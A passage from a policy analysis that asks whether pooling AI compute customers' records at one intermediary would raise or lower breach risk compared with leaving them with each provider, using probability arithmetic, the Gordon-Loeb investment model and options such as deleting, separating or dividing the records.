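The proof takes the providers' own risk as fixed, but an intermediary might reduce it, for example by refusing a front company that wanted to rent machines next to its target's. With these figures, though, vetting would have to cut D by about 40 percent just to offset the risk from the extra copy.

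Otherwise, pooling can lower the risk only if providers stop keeping the records the intermediary takes, or never collect them. Providers must keep customers' names, contact details, chip-hours, machine locations and login records for billing and repairs, but they don't need to keep ownership papers, identity documents or the reasons for a vetting decision.

This splits the register in two. An intermediary that adds up a customer's usage across providers needs a copy of the usage totals, and the providers can't delete theirs. Pooling therefore adds to the risk for workload details, and the only defence of it is that regulators get something worth the risk. For ownership papers, pooling could reduce the risk, because a developer that rents from three providers might otherwise give the same papers to all three. If each has a 5 percent chance of a breach, the chance that at least one loses them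 is

1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14 percent.

A single copy at an intermediary no safer than those providers would be at much less risk.

Deleting the names from the stock-trading database removed the extra term and left D, the risk from the brokers' own copies, as it was.

### Richer targets attract more attempts

A 5 percent chance of a breach depends on how hard people try as well as on how good the security is. Geer and colleagues treat risk as the chance of an attack, multiplied by the chance that it succeeds and the damage if it does. A single pool may be harder to breach than many separate holders, but it may also attract more attacks and suffer more damage when one succeeds. Geer and colleagues cite a model in which writers of malicious software ignore Apple's computers until these make up about a sixth of the market, because Windows offers a larger reward for the same work.

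They also consider a small firm that stops 75 percent of attacks and could hand its security to a big firm that stops 99.9 percent. If each firm would face one attack, the small firm should hand it over. But if the big firm faces 288 attacks for every one on the small firm, its chance of stopping them all falls below 75 percent, and the small firm is better off handling its own security.

The same thing could happen to an intermediary. Suppose a serious attempt has a 0.5 percent chance of getting into the pool, a tenth of a provider's yearly 5 percent. With five attempts a year, the pool's chance of a breach is

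1 − 0.995^5 ≈ 2.5 percent,

which uses up its whole advantage in the campaign example. With ten attempts it is 4.9 percent, almost the same as a provider's.

Multiplying chances like this assumes that attempts are independent. But a state's hackers learn from each failure, so their tenth attempt is probably better than their first, and the formula may understate the risk to the pool. Geer and colleagues point out that multiplication can also help a defender who sets up several barriers. If an intruder has to pass three barriers and each stops nine in ten attempts, only one attempt in a thousand succeeds, provided that the barriers don't share a password or a flaw.

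Spies sometimes target small holders too, especially as AI tools make break-ins easier to attempt. SC Media reports that Salt Typhoon got into Viasat and Windstream as well as AT&T and Verizon.

### What a pool would spend on defence

An intermediary that holds more valuable information also has more reason to protect it. *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) gives the standard model of how much a firm should spend on security. Each extra dollar reduces the chance of a breach by less than the dollar before, so the firm should spend until another dollar would prevent only one dollar of expected loss. A firm with more valuable information reaches that point later, so it should spend more.

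One of the formulas they study, in its simplest form, makes the chance of a breach

1 / (αz + 1),

where α measures how well the money works. This version assumes that an attack is certain and would always succeed against a firm that spent nothing. The best spending is then (√(αL) − 1)/α, which leaves a breach chance of 1/√(αL). The more there is to lose, the lower the chance the firm will accept.

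Let α be 0.00004 per dollar, so that the first $25,000 halves the chance of a breach, and let each provider stand to lose $10 million. A provider will then choose the 5 percent used above. The pool would stand to lose 20 times as much if harm is proportional, and 400 times as much if it grows with the square:

| Holder | Potential loss | Best yearly spending | Chance of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
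| One provider | $10 million | $475,000 | 5% |
| Pool, proportional harm | $200 million | $2.2 million | 1.1% |
| Pool, harm growing with the square | $4 billion | $10 million | 0.25% |

The pool is below its break-even point in both cases, at 1.1 percent against 5 percent and 0.25 percent against 0.49 percent. The best economic argument for an intermediary is in the last row, where the pool spends about as much as all twenty providers combined ($9.5 million), but on one set of systems.

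This depends on the intermediary treating its customers' losses as its own. Equifax's history suggests it might not, since most of the harm would fall on AI developers and the government. If the managers counted only 1 percent of the $4 billion loss, they would spend $975,000 and accept a 2.5 percent chance of a breach, which is no better than the providers in the campaign example. Providers presumably ignore some of their customers' losses too, but their customers can at least leave. A law that set the intermediary's security standard directly would be safer than relying on its managers' incentives.

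Gordon and Loeb also hold the threat fixed, so their firm never attracts more attacks by having more to steal. They say their model isn't meant for national assets or catastrophic losses, and a register that included every leading AI developer might well count as a national asset. They also don't model separate sets of information with correlated risks, such as those held by twenty providers facing one campaign. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) extends their static model to attacks that come in clusters.

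The model's best-known result is a limit on spending. Gordon and Loeb proved that, for the two families of formulas they studied, a firm should never spend more than about 37 percent of its expected loss. This isn't a general law, so it doesn't justify a legal cap on an intermediary's budget. Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, constructed an example in which the right figure is up to 50 percent. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) models an attacker who also weighs costs and rewards, and finds that the defender should then generally spend more than Gordon and Loeb's model suggests, sometimes as much as the entire potential loss. A foreign intelligence service choosing its targets is much closer to that attacker than to a fixed threat.

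### Unequal shares

Real providers don't hold a twentieth each. A few hyperscalers and established neoclouds supply most AI compute. Economists measure this kind of concentration by squaring each company's share and adding the results, and the same sum, H, fits into the calculation. With p as each provider's chance of a breach and harm growing with the square, the expected loss is

p² + p(1 − p)H.

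Twenty equal shares give H = 20 × 0.05² = 0.05 and the same expected loss as before, 0.0049. Suppose instead that one provider has 40 percent of the files, another has 20 percent, two have 10 percent each, and sixteen small ones split the remaining 20 percent equally. H rises to 0.22 and the expected loss to 0.013. The pool then breaks even at 1.3 percent instead of 0.49 percent, because four providers already held most of the files.

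That assumes the largest provider is no safer than the smallest. If the four big ones each had a 2 percent chance of a breach and the small ones kept their 5 percent, the expected loss would fall back to about 0.005, almost exactly where it started. So the answer depends on whether big providers are safer, and the evidence is mixed. Geer and colleagues cite a finding that smaller financial firms suffer larger direct losses from security incidents, possibly because they spend less on protection. They also cite data on 300 organisations, in which those with more than 5,000 employees typically took 47 days longer than small ones to fix half of the flaws that had not yet been exploited.

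An intermediary would be unusual because it could hold extremely valuable files with a staff of a few dozen. It might repair its systems as fast as a small firm if it had a large firm's budget.

### Deleting, separating and dividing

Discarding identity documents after checking them reduces what a thief can take. Suppose the documents account for a fifth of the harm from losing the full set. If the intermediary discards them and the providers would have kept them, a breach of the pool does 0.8 units of harm instead of 1, and the pool's break-even point in the campaign example rises from 2.5 to 3.1 percent. But the providers could discard them too. Expected losses would then fall by a fifth under both arrangements, and the break-even point would return to 2.5 percent. Deletion is therefore a weak reason to choose a pool, though it is a good idea under either arrangement.

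Deleting passport scans quickly also does less against an intruder who stays. A body that checked 500 customers a year and kept each scan for a week would have about ten scans at any moment. But an intruder who stayed for five months, as IDScan's did by the company's account, could still copy about 200 as they came in.

Not collecting data at all is better protection, partly because it prevents accidents. When the SEC approved the removal of names from the stock-trading database in January 2026, it also removed companies' tax numbers. Brokers submitted these unscrambled, and they have as many digits as a Social Security number, so a broker could have entered a person's number there by mistake. The deletion of trading records older than three years, by contrast, was one of several measures meant to save money, according to Markets Media's *SEC Deletes CAT Data Older than Three Years* (2026).

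Separating identities from workload details changes the comparison more. Take a single pool with a 2 percent chance of a breach, and so an expected loss of 0.02. Split it into two offices, one with the names and the other with usage records under customer codes. Let each half be worth a quarter of the whole on its own, and give each office an independent 2 percent chance of a breach. The expected loss is

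2 × 0.02 × 0.98 × 0.25 + 0.02² × 1 ≈ 0.010,

about half of what it was. If half of each office's risk came from a login that opened both, the loss would be about 0.015, and half of the benefit would be gone. Usage records that gave away the largest customers without their names would reduce it further.

Dividing the customers' files equally among four intermediaries appears to reduce the expected loss from a breach, though by less if they share software. If the theft of every file counts as a loss of 1, and the loss rises with the square of the share stolen, a single body with a 2 percent chance of a breach has an expected loss of 0.02. For four intermediaries, each with an independent 2 percent chance, the total is about 0.005. If all four use the same software, and flaws in it account for half of each one's risk, the total is about 0.013, because one flaw can expose every file.

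But the four bodies might not stay as safe as the one they replaced. In Gordon and Loeb's model, a body with a quarter of the customers and a sixteenth of the potential loss would rationally spend less on security. In the $4 billion example, each of the four would accept a 1 percent chance of a breach, while the single pool accepted 0.25 percent. Their combined expected loss would be 0.26 percent of the single pool's potential loss, instead of 0.25 percent, for almost the same total spending. Dividing the register would help only if a law held each body to the security standard of a single pool.

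Splitting customers among four intermediaries would also weaken the vetting. The intermediaries would have to divide customers by parent company so that one of them saw all of a company's rentals, but they could not do this for a company that hides its ownership. If such a company had three subsidiaries and each was assigned at random, the chance of all three going to the same intermediary would be 1 in 16. The chance of all three going to different intermediaries would be 3/4 × 2/4, or 37.5 percent, and in that case no intermediary would have more to compare than a single cloud provider does now.
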